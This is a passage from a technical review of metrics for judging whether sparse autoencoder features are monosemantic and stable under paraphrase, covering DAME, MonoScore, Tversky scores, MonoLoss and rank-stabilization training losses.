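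Words with several senses allow a more direct check that needs labels but no description of the feature. Suppose we collect sentences containing "bank" and label each one as meaning a lender or the edge of a river. A feature for lenders should fire on "bank" only in the first group. But a feature that fires in both groups may represent the word "bank", which is also one concept, so we need to know what the feature is supposed to represent before we count this as a failure. The test also detects only confusions between meanings that share a spelling, so the feature for Socrates and Los Angeles would pass.

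### DAME and the most active features

Zhang and Wang argue that SAE features should work as "atomic interpretable units", the basic pieces for explaining a model. They derive five requirements: each feature has one meaning, no two features duplicate each other, the set covers all the relevant concepts, no feature is dead, and only a few are active at a time. For the first requirement, they propose Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), which changes how features are chosen and what the judge is asked.

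Most evaluations average over features as if each mattered equally, but some features do far more of the work than others. DAME measures a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

It averages this share over many inputs, ranks the features by the average and samples 20 from each quarter of the ranking. The top quarter, Q1, contains the most dominant features.

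For each sampled feature, a language model (Mistral-7B) reads the 20 text sequences with the strongest activations, without seeing the activation values, and writes a description, which the instructions limit to 15 words. A judge then uses the description to rank three other sequences, with high, medium and low activation, by activation strength. Only the exact order counts as correct, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

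Ranking can test whether a description gets the strength of a feature's activation right, which yes-or-no questions can't. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features with known rules and wrote two descriptions of each, one correct and one that swapped the conditions for high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activation levels did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods for at most 22. The yes-or-no methods were bound to do poorly because both descriptions give the same conditions for whether the feature fires.

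Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked 61.8% of the triples correctly for Q1 features and 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang take this to mean that the features contributing most are systematically less monosemantic. But the gap is small, appears in only 65% of the SAEs, and reverses in their own GPT-2 Small SAEs. The overall gap doesn't seem to come from dominant features firing more often, since about two points remained when they compared features that fire at similar rates.

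The evidence from larger models is weaker. Q1 scored lower in 75% of the SAEs tested on Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42%, 50% and 42% of those tested on the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3. If dominance made no difference, we would expect Q1 to score lower in about half. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which language models serve as the explainer and the judge. On six SAEs, it ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points as Zhang and Wang switched between Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol in these roles.

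They also ran a test without a judge, on SAEs trained on artificial data with 128 known concepts. It measures how often the same concept is present when a feature fires, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no more often than chance. With 1,024 features, the average was 0.085 for Q1 and 0.104 for the rest. The difference was consistent across SAEs but tiny compared with either group's distance from 1.

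DAME still allows descriptions that list several triggers. Even a 15-word description can mention both Socrates and Los Angeles, and the actual descriptions averaged about 23 words. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score shows that a description predicts the feature, but not that the feature represents only one concept.

### MonoScore

Pach and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for image features that needs no descriptions. If a feature has one meaning, the images that activate it should resemble one another. An encoder, a separate neural network that turns each image into a vector, supplies the measure of resemblance. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, give the definition as follows. Let $a_n$ be the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between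 the encoder's vectors for images $n$ and $m$. Then

$$\text{MonoScore} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

This score is a weighted average of the similarity between all pairs of images, where a pair counts heavily only if the feature fires strongly on both. Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 on three images and 0 on all others, so only those three affect the score.

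| Pair | Weight $a_n a_m$ | Similarity $s_{nm}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.808 |

The score is $0.808 / 1.16 \approx 0.70$. A plain average of the three similarities would be 0.47. Weighting by activation reduces the influence of the third image, which resembles neither of the others.

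The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so the direct calculation soon becomes impractical. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues avoid it by keeping three running totals. Let $h_n$ be the encoder's vector for image $n$, scaled to length one, and let

$$u = \sum_n a_n, \qquad v = \sum_n a_n^2, \qquad w = \sum_n a_n h_n.$$

If we expand $\|w\|^2$, each image paired with itself contributes $a_n^2$, and each pair of different images contributes $2 a_n a_m s_{nm}$. Subtracting $v$ and halving therefore leaves the numerator of the score. The same expansion of $u^2$ gives the denominator, so

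$$\text{MonoScore} = \frac{\|w\|^2 - v}{u^2 - v}.$$

In the example, $u = 2$, $v = 1.68$ and $\|w\|^2 = 3.296$, which gives $1.616 / 2.32 \approx 0.70$ again. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the data. For 65,536 images, it cut the time on one graphics processor from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

The reliability of the score depends on the encoder used to compare images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, compared three encoders on Mini-ImageNet, a small collection of photographs. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, which learns from images alone; 0.33 for BLIP2, which combines images and text; and 0.52 for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP's vectors tend to point in similar directions, so even unlike images appear similar. When they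 scored the same SAEs with each encoder, CLIP gave the highest MonoScores and DINOv3 the lowest.

The MonoScore a feature would get by chance therefore depends on the encoder. A feature that fired at random would score about 0.52 with this CLIP encoder and 0.07 with DINOv3, because its score would be the average similarity between random pairs of images. A score of 0.5 would thus be no better than chance with CLIP but could be excellent with DINOv3. Subtracting the average for random pairs would correct the overall level, but not an encoder's more specific mistakes, such as treating two unrelated objects as similar because both appear on a white background.

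MonoScore can also be too low for a feature that does have one meaning, because the score is higher for concepts whose examples look alike as whole images. A feature for the colour red should fire on red apples, cars and sunsets, but an image encoder may place these far apart.

### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the outside encoder by comparing images through the SAE's own features. They treat each image as the set of features active on it, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its average activation on the training data. For two images with sets $A$ and $B$, the psychologist Amos Tversky's measure of similarity is

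$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}.$$

The terms count the features active on both images, only on the first, and only on the second. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha = \beta = 1$, so the measure is the number of shared features divided by the number active on either image. To score a feature, they draw up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active and average the results. They illustrate the reasoning with a feature for birds' wings, which should often fire alongside features for beaks and feathers.

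With DINOv3, the Tversky score and MonoScore mostly rank features similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. The correlation was less consistent with CLIP, as we would expect if CLIP's geometry distorts MonoScore. Even with DINOv3, the two scores sometimes rank features differently. One feature fired on islands and musical instruments, and another on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The second had a lower Tversky score (0.05 against 0.12) but a slightly higher MonoScore.

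Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing features. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features, deleted the features most important for a class and measured how much accuracy fell. For SAEs trained on CLIP, the average Tversky score predicted this drop better than MonoScore did. This test compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that the score identifies the right individual features.

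Scoring an SAE with its own features creates other problems. Suppose two images each have ten active features and share only the one being scored. Their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. If the dictionary contained ten copies of that feature, all firing together, the same two images would share ten features out of 28, and their similarity would be 0.36. Similarity also depends on how many features are active. With 64 active per image instead of ten, a single shared feature gives a similarity of only 1/127. Scores from SAEs with different L0 are therefore hard to compare.

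The Tversky score also can't separate one concept from two that usually occur together. In the bird example, a feature that merged wings and beaks would still fire on images with many features in common. A feature for the colour red would again score poorly because red appears in many different settings.

### Adding MonoScore to the training loss

Because the one-pass formula is cheap and differentiable, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues could train on it. At each step, MonoLoss computes the score of every active feature over the current batch of images and adds one minus the average to the usual loss:

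$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{SAE} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \overline{\text{MonoScore}}\big)$$

In the three-image example, if the feature stops firing on the third image, only the first pair remains and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.90. In general, the loss pushes down a feature's activation on any image whose similarity to the others is below the current score. This is desirable if the third image is unrelated to the concept. But the push is the same if the image is an unusual example of the concept, such as a polar bear photographed indoors, and then only the reconstruction error counteracts it.

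Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the outputs of three image networks: CLIP, SigLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. They used four types of SAE (BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and ReLU) and two datasets (ImageNet and Open Images). MonoScore rose in 23 of the 24 combinations and fell slightly in the other, the ReLU SAE on SigLIP2 and ImageNet. For BatchTopK on CLIP and Open Images, it rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance explained fell only from 78.6% to 78.1%. The largest increase, from 0.245 to 0.646, was for BatchTopK on the ViT and ImageNet, where the variance explained fell from 78.7% to 76.3%.

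The reported 4% increase in training time comes from one set-up, a BatchTopK SAE trained on precomputed CLIP vectors. An epoch took 7.08 seconds instead of 6.81, while the pairwise version took 1,127 seconds. The 4% doesn't include running the encoder on the images, which would matter if the vectors were not already available.

### Whether the improvement is real

A higher MonoScore after training on MonoScore shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the features have one meaning, because training may have exploited the score's weaknesses. Pach and colleagues checked MonoScore against human judgements, but they did so before anyone trained features to raise it.

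Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues encountered this problem when they used MonoLoss to fine-tune image classifiers. When they applied it directly, the network overfit to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They avoided this by inserting an extra layer and applying the loss there. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, accuracy on ImageNet then rose from 80.34% to 80.93% at the largest loss weight they tried, but was slightly below 80.34% at the three smaller weights. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether MonoLoss helps in general.

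Class purity is the share of an SAE feature's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class, so it doesn't use the encoder's similarities. It rose in all twelve combinations of network and SAE type. For BatchTopK SAEs, it went from 0.152 to 0.723 on the ViT, from 0.144 to 0.462 on CLIP and from 0.233 to 0.326 on SigLIP2. For ReLU SAEs, it stayed below 0.08. These gains are evidence that the features became more selective, because the class labels did not come from MonoScore.

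However, class purity, like MonoScore, does not fall when a feature misses cases of its concept. A feature that fires on five of the fifty polar bears in the ImageNet validation set, and on nothing else, has a purity of 1. A perfect feature for dogs would have low purity, because ImageNet gives each breed its own class. A feature that fired equally on ten breeds would have a purity of 0.1. Both measures can therefore reward feature splitting, and neither can detect absorption.

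Purity also depends on how often features fire. The validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, so a feature with a purity of 0.723 can fire on at most 69 of them. In the TopK SAEs, 64 features are active per image, which comes to about 390 images per feature if activations are spread evenly. A feature that fires on 390 images can't have a purity above 0.13. An average well above that means either that fewer features are active or that many features fire rarely while a minority fire on far more images. In the second case, the average is a poor measure of the features that account for most activations. Zhang and Wang make the same objection to other scores.

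*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) uses the same image networks as *MonoLoss*, which Hosseini also co-wrote. With no new loss, the purity of TopK features on the ViT was 0.244 with 32 active features, 0.127 with 64 and 0.065 with 128. Halving the number of active features roughly doubled purity, so a fair test of any loss has to hold that number constant.

Their own method adds a sparsity penalty to TopK. An ordinary TopK SAE ignores every activation outside the top $k$, so training does not discourage a feature from activating just below the cut-off on many unrelated images. The penalty pushes these unused activations towards zero, but only for features that make the top $k$ somewhere in the batch, since penalising the others could make them stop activating altogether. It does not compare images with each other. The table compares its effect with that of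 MonoLoss, with 64 active features in each case. MonoScore and variance explained are measured on Open Images, and purity on ImageNet.

| Network and method | MonoScore | Variance explained | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MonoLoss | 0.386 → 0.498 | 75.8% → 74.4% | 0.159 → 0.251 |
| CLIP, sparsity penalty | 0.386 → 0.424 | 75.8% → 75.9% | 0.150 → 0.207 |
| SigLIP2, MonoLoss | 0.548 → 0.579 | 56.7% → 55.4% | 0.340 → 0.416 |
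| SigLIP2, sparsity penalty | 0.519 → 0.545 | 75.2% → 75.3% | 0.240 → 0.267 |
| ViT, MonoLoss | 0.128 → 0.363 | 70.2% → 66.1% | 0.128 → 0.431 |
| ViT, sparsity penalty | 0.129 → 0.217 | 70.4% → 70.6% | 0.127 → 0.174 |

The penalty achieves part of the improvement without worsening reconstruction. On CLIP, it produces about a third of MonoLoss's gain in MonoScore and more than half of its gain in purity. So some of MonoLoss's effect may come from suppressing weak activations, which doesn't require a similarity score. The comparison is rough, because the two SigLIP2 baselines clearly differ. Jacquier and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength by its effect on MonoScore in validation data, so their MonoScores are not an entirely independent test either.

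The objection therefore applies to MonoScore itself but doesn't account for the rise in purity. MonoLoss seems to make features more selective, but we would need a measure of missed cases to show that they still cover their concepts. One such measure is feature sensitivity (the probability that a feature stays active on a paraphrase). The experiments also used only images. A version for language models would need a reliable measure of similarity between words in context, and errors in that measure would become part of the training signal.

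### Where the scores disagree

A feature can have one clear meaning at its strongest activations and several at weaker ones. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show two such features from an SAE trained without MonoLoss. One fired most strongly on polar bears and ice, and more weakly on sports and food. The other fired most strongly on surgeons and operating rooms, and more weakly on shoes, X-rays and football. A person who looked only at the top images would have given both features a clear label. After training with MonoLoss, the feature with the same index as the first fired mostly on bears throughout its range.

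Paulo and colleagues had the same problem with descriptions. The explainer's descriptions were too narrow when it received only the strongest examples and too broad when it received a uniform sample. Sampling evenly from each level of activation worked better. MonoScore includes weak activations but gives them little weight, so a feature with a few strong, similar images can score high despite a long tail of unrelated ones. The Tversky score gives every activation above the threshold the same weight and ignores the rest.

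The type of question can also change the conclusion about the same features. Zhang and Wang used yes-or-no questions to rescore the features of two SAEs in which Q1 had been 11.8 and 9.5 points worse than the rest under DAME. The gap disappeared, with Q1 ahead by 0.1 and 0.4 points. They had picked these SAEs because DAME showed a gap, so selection may explain some of the difference.

Good reconstruction also doesn't imply good interpretability. In 246 SAEs from SAEBench, a public collection of SAEs and tests, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between automated interpretation scores and the language model's performance when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations. The correlation was −0.88 among SAEs with about 4,000 features.

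During training, developers often watch a combination of three measures that take little compute: the share of dead features, the number of active features and the reconstruction error. Zhang and Wang ranked groups of SAEs by such a composite and compared the ranking with DAME. The rank correlation was 0.71 with the DAME score for Q1, the features with the largest average share of activation, and 0.36 with the score for all features. This suggests that the composite tracks the quality of the most dominant features better than that of the whole dictionary. Zhang and Wang recommend it to people who care mainly about a feature's strongest activations, but the Q1 result doesn't support that, because DAME tests each Q1 feature at high, medium and low levels. Even for Q1, the composite is a poor way to choose the best SAE, since its ten best groups and DAME's ten best had only one or two in common.

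## Keeping a feature active when the wording changes

Feature sensitivity measures some of the missed cases that MonoScore and class purity overlook. It is the probability that a feature active on one text is still active on a paraphrase of it. Let $A_i(x) = 1$ if feature $i$ is active on text $x$, and let $\mathrm{Para}(x)$ be the distribution of paraphrases of $x$. Then

$$S_i = E_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big].$$

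If a feature fires on ten texts and stays active on 21 of their 30 paraphrases (three per text), its sensitivity is 0.7. Sensitivity resembles recall, but measuring it doesn't require a complete list of true cases because the starting texts are ones the feature already fires on.

### Similar texts written by a language model

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to estimate sensitivity for thousands of features. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, including its ten strongest activations, and marked the tokens that trigger it. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties, and the sensitivity score is the share of these that activate the feature. GPT-4.1-mini received no description of the feature, so a bad description could not lower the score. The new texts were similar to the excerpts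 but did not paraphrase them. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the new texts were other sentences about watermelons that kept the trigger word in a different context.

Tian and colleagues applied this method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. They call this "many", though the other 94% fired on more than half of the new texts. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24, so neither score can replace the other. Sensitivity had almost no correlation (0.06) with how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles its nearest neighbour's.

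A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad texts, but bad writing explains few of the failures. Annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with controls, to the feature's real excerpts, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven SAE designs from SAEBench. One was the Matryoshka SAE, which is built to reduce absorption, so absorption is probably not the only cause. At a given width, SAEs with more active features per token had slightly higher sensitivity.

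These averages exclude a large part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 excerpts in two million tokens. They also dropped features that often failed to fire on their own excerpts when the excerpts were cut to about 20 tokens. The second filter alone removed 51% of the features tested at the smallest width and 79% at the largest, so the sensitivity of most features in the largest dictionaries is unknown.

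The method can also fail to detect absorption, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to keep every consistent pattern in the excerpts. If a feature for mathematics never fires on algebra, its excerpts contain no algebra, and the new texts may contain none either.

### Paraphrases and the active budget

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features, on paraphrases. GPT-4o rewrote each source text with different words and sentence structure, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was the same. The main comparisons use layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and 148 pairs of texts.

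Huang and colleagues grouped features by how often they fire and focused on those they call "rare", which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors. The name is misleading because most features in their dictionary of 12,288 fired even less often. About 2,600 were rare in this sense, while nearly 8,800 fell below the 0.5% limit and were left out of the sensitivity averages. Tian and colleagues included features that fire hundreds of times less often than that limit.

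Developers usually increase a dictionary's width and active budget together. To separate their effects, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three budgets, three times each. The table gives the averages for each budget. The last column is the share of inputs with a near tie at the cutoff, where the last selected feature outscores the first rejected one by less than 0.01.

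| Active budget $k$ | Rare-feature sensitivity | Inputs with a near tie |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made little difference to sensitivity, which averaged 0.575 for 3,072 features, 0.589 for 6,144 and 0.570 for 12,288. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity but improved reconstruction, reducing the squared error at the largest width from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose $k$ by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the setting with the lowest sensitivity.

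When Huang and colleagues increased width from 3,072 to 12,288 and $k$ from 32 to 128 together, sensitivity fell about as much for features that fire on 5% to 50% of vectors (from 0.683 to 0.617) as for rare features (from 0.650 to 0.585). These figures don't support their description of the loss as specific to rare features. Only the most common features kept a sensitivity near 1, and the larger dictionary had just 24 of them.

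Longer training also lowered sensitivity. For the largest SAE, the sensitivity figure for rare features fell from 0.793 with 200,000 training tokens to 0.748 with one million and 0.585 with ten million, and it may still have been falling.

### Why weak activations drop out

The explanation that Huang and colleagues propose is that many rare features score only just high enough to be selected. Let $a_i(x)$ be the score that the encoder gives feature $i$ before selection, and let $c_i(x)$ be the $k$th highest score among all the other features. The feature's margin is $m_i(x) = a_i(x) - c_i(x)$, and TopK selects the feature if the margin is positive. If a paraphrase changes the margin by $\eta_i$, a selected feature drops out when

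$$\eta_i < -m_i(x).$$

A feature with a small margin can become inactive even if the paraphrase barely changes its score, because a few other features now score higher.

One of their examples is a sentence about the band BIGBANG. The source describes music that "transcends language", and the paraphrase describes a group that "surpasses language barriers". One rare feature ranked 128th on the source, the last place in the budget, with a margin of 0.022. On the paraphrase it ranked 155th and was not selected. This change in rank does not necessarily mean that an active feature was lost, because the SAE sets negative scores to zero after selection. Huang and colleagues warn that features in the last places often have negative scores, so they are selected but inactive.

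The margin on the source text predicts which features a paraphrase will remove. If we pick one feature that dropped out and one that stayed, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin about 73% of the time at layer 8, and 75% to 85% of the time at six other layers. When Huang and colleagues sorted cases into eight equal groups by margin, the share that dropped out fell steadily from 94% in the group nearest the cutoff to 0.6% in the farthest. The 94% probably overestimates the rate for active features, because the groups seem to include every selected feature, even those with scores below zero. They contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs.

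The problem also occurs outside TopK SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, where each feature has its own threshold, 62% of the activations closest to the threshold disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above it. The average score also fell in every group. We expect some decline because we start with features that happened to score high on the source text, and a second measurement tends to be less extreme.

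A larger $k$ may lower average sensitivity by adding weaker activations to the average, which is a simpler explanation than crowding at the cutoff. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lets the features ranked 33rd to 128th by score be active too, and each of these weaker activations counts as much as a strong one. The average could therefore fall even if strong activations were as reliable as before.

This could also explain why Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect, that SAEs with more active features were more sensitive. Their texts imitate excerpts on which the feature fires strongly, and when more features are allowed to be active, a strong activation can weaken more before it drops out. The two studies also used different kinds of rewording, and neither tested this explanation. Whether or not it is right, the margin is useful to someone reading an SAE's output, because it can be computed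 without paraphrases and activations with small margins deserve less trust.

### Pairwise rank stabilization

Huang and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training loss. It keeps the usual reconstruction loss on individual tokens and adds a penalty computed from pairs of texts:

1. Run a source text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$ through GPT-2, and average the activation vectors over the tokens of each text, which leaves one vector per text.
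2. Find the set $S(x)$ of features that are active on the source.
3. On the paraphrase, find the $R$ features that rank just below the cutoff. With $k = 128$ and $R = 8$, these are the features ranked 129th to 136th. Call this set $H_R(x')$.
4. Combine the scores of these competitors into a single number, $B_R(x')$.
5. Penalise every feature in $S(x)$ that does not beat this number on the paraphrase by a small amount $\gamma$.

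The combined score and the penalty are

$$B_R(x') = \tau\Big(\log \sum_{j \in H_R(x')} e^{a_j(x')/\tau} - \log R\Big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \lambda\,E_{i \in S(x)}\big[\gamma - \big(a_i(x') - B_R(x')\big)\big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. $B_R$ is a smooth average that gives more weight to the higher scores. Huang and colleagues set $\tau = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.004$.

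Suppose all eight competitors score 0.30 on the paraphrase, so $B_R = 0.30$. A feature that was active on the source but scores 0.25 on the paraphrase adds $0.01 - (0.25 - 0.30) = 0.06$ to the average inside the penalty. Training can reduce this by raising the feature's score or lowering its competitors' scores. Once the feature reaches 0.31, the penalty is zero and the loss stops pushing the score up.

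A feature can be inactive even when the penalty is zero, because the loss corrects the order of the features' scores but not their sign. If the scores near the cutoff are negative, a feature can rank above the competing features and still have an activation of zero.

### Comparing the losses

Huang and colleagues compared this loss with several alternatives, using SAEs with 12,288 features and $k = 128$. Each figure is averaged over five training runs and measured on the 148 validation pairs. A feature is alive if it fires on at least one activation vector.

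| Added loss | What it rewards | Rare-feature sensitivity | Change in points | Squared error | Alive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.585 | | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency | The same set of active features on both texts | 0.655 | +7.1 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment | Similar activations on both texts | 0.505 | −8.0 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Global margin | A wide gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | −15.6 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
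| Rare-band margin | Clearance above the cutoff for rare features only | 0.562 | −2.3 | 0.819 | 97.3% |
| Rank stabilization | Source features that outrank their competitors on the paraphrase | 0.707 | +12.3 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Contrastive alignment made rare features less sensitive even though it rewards agreement between paraphrases. This may be because a few strong activations dominate the similarity between two activation vectors, so training can make the vectors more alike without preserving the weak activations.

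The global margin loss halved the share of near ties, from 54% to 27%, as intended. But it also quadrupled the reconstruction error, and about a quarter of the features stopped firing. Rank stabilization left the share of near ties at 54%, so it must have worked by changing which features stay above the cutoff. Two other losses that act on the gap changed sensitivity by half a point or less.

The advantage of rank stabilization over paraphrase consistency is less certain than it appears in the table. Huang and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of $\lambda$ and $R$ and chose the best on these same pairs. All sixteen improved on the baseline, but their average sensitivity was 0.672, less than two points above paraphrase consistency. The four with the smallest $\lambda$ did worse than paraphrase consistency.

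To correct for this selection, they tested the chosen setting on 1,712 pairs made from 856 texts that they hadn't used to choose it. Sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 points. This is the most reliable estimate of the improvement on GPT-2, although a rare feature still failed to stay active in almost half of the cases. Huang and colleagues report no result for paraphrase consistency on these pairs, so we don't know whether the simpler loss would have done as well.

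The baseline for rare-feature sensitivity is uncertain. In a separate comparison of the global margin loss, the SAEs without an added loss have a sensitivity of 0.454 instead of 0.585. These appear to be the same SAEs, because their reconstruction error, share of near ties and share of alive features all match. Huang and colleagues also say they used the same evaluation procedure. With the lower baseline, the global margin loss reduces sensitivity by only 3.0 points instead of 15.6, but it harms reconstruction by the same amount.

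The lower figure also fits the experiment on width and budget better. If the SAEs with 12,288 features and $k = 128$ had scored 0.585 in that experiment, those with the same width and smaller budgets would have averaged about 0.56. Sensitivity at this width, the largest, would then not have fallen as $k$ increased.

### Results on other models

The gain almost vanished on larger language models. Rank stabilization raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it from 0.647 to 0.639 on Gemma-2-9B. With three training runs per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

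Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss has more room to help when the share of near ties is larger. Qwen had near ties on 74% of inputs and Gemma on about 18%, which fits the direction of the two results. However, Qwen's rare features were already very reliable despite the many near ties, while Gemma's were about as unreliable as GPT-2's despite far fewer near ties. Training the GPT-2 SAE for longer also reduced its share of near ties from 67% to 54%, yet sensitivity fell by about 21 points. The share of near ties is therefore a poor guide to an SAE's reliability, even though the margin of an individual activation predicts whether that activation will survive a paraphrase.

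The Gemma results also complicate the finding that width hardly matters. With $k$ fixed at 64, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647. This agrees with the decline Tian and colleagues found, although only about half of the larger dictionary's features ever fired.

### What averaging over tokens does

Both the rank loss and the sensitivity test use one averaged vector per text, but people normally read SAE features token by token. Before selection, the encoder's score is a linear function of the activation vector plus an offset, so the score for the averaged vector is the average of the token scores. Suppose a feature scores 5 on one word in a text of 20 tokens and −0.2 on the others. Its score for the text is $(5 - 19 \times 0.2)/20 = 0.06$. Averaging has almost cancelled the strong response to that word, so a small change elsewhere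 in the text can push the score below zero.

Averaging therefore weakens the features that respond to particular words, which may partly explain why rare features have such small margins. It also leaves few of these features to test. The rare-feature sensitivity on the 148 pairs was calculated from about 918 cases of an active feature, or roughly six per pair. A loss that stabilises features on averaged vectors may have little effect on the activations that researchers inspect.

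Comparing features token by token is harder with paraphrases because the words no longer line up. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the noun and adding adjectives, for example by changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each, and compared the features active on the noun before and after. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun switched off, and adding more adjectives switched off more of them. If an SAE listed the properties of an object, the features for "shovel" should have stayed active and those for "yellow" should have joined them.

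Most of these results come from Gemma 3 270M, but the pattern was similar in larger models and across the SAE types tested. A TopK SAE with a full budget can't avoid some loss, because every new active feature displaces an old one. In other designs, absorption could explain losses if a narrower feature for yellow tools replaced the one for shovels. But Matryoshka SAEs showed much the same losses, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause.

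Bolik and colleagues also looked at the scores of lost features that had been active in earlier layers. At the noun, about 80% of these scores were close to zero, and few were strongly negative. The adjective apparently left these features with too little support to fire, rather than actively suppressing them. This fits the account based on margins. However, Bolik and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to paraphrases. Adding an adjective also changes the meaning, so some change in the active features is correct.

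Ordinary rewording is a milder test than a deliberate attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) shows that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can alter SAE activations while hardly affecting the language model's own activations.

### Invariance or reluctance to switch off

High sensitivity alone does not show that a feature tracks meaning, because a feature that is always on has a sensitivity of 1. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an invariant feature as one that is stable when the wording changes but still distinguishes texts with different meanings.

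Huang and colleagues partly tested the second condition by checking how often rare features active on a source text were also active on a paraphrase of a different text.

| | Active on the text's own paraphrase | Active on another text's paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| Rank stabilization | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |

Rank stabilization made features 6.5 points more likely to stay active on the correct paraphrase, but also 5.5 points more likely to be active on an unrelated one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from features staying active regardless of the text, with perhaps one point from better distinguishing the correct paraphrase from unrelated ones. The split is uncertain because the standard errors for the unrelated texts are 2.8 points without rank stabilization and 1.7 points with it. Huang and colleagues also mention a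 separate check in which false alarms on unrelated text stayed low, but they give no figures for it.

The rate for unrelated texts was already high before they added the loss. These features fire on at most 5% of activation vectors in the sample used to measure frequency, yet about 45% of those active on one text were also active on an unrelated text. Averaging may again be responsible, because averaged vectors from different texts probably have a lot in common. A feature that responds to what they share will stay active under almost any paraphrase, whatever the text means.

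The rank loss permits this result because it compares each text only with its own paraphrase and does not penalise a feature for staying active on other texts. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in a model that answers questions about medical images. When training rewarded only agreement between paraphrased questions, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a term that rewarded correct answers prevented this.

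An SAE cannot fail so completely, because it still has to reconstruct its inputs and a fixed budget prevents all its features from staying on. But an individual feature can still fire on inputs that lack its concept. Other training losses address this directly. For example, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a loss for neighbouring tokens that also discourages similarity between different samples, so that features do not become constant.

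Ranking losses by sensitivity alone could therefore favour the wrong loss. Contrastive methods usually push unrelated texts apart as well as pulling paraphrases together, so contrastive alignment might have reduced activity on unrelated texts by more than the 8.0 points of sensitivity it lost. Huang and colleagues report the comparison with unrelated texts only for the baseline and rank stabilization, so their results don't rule this out.

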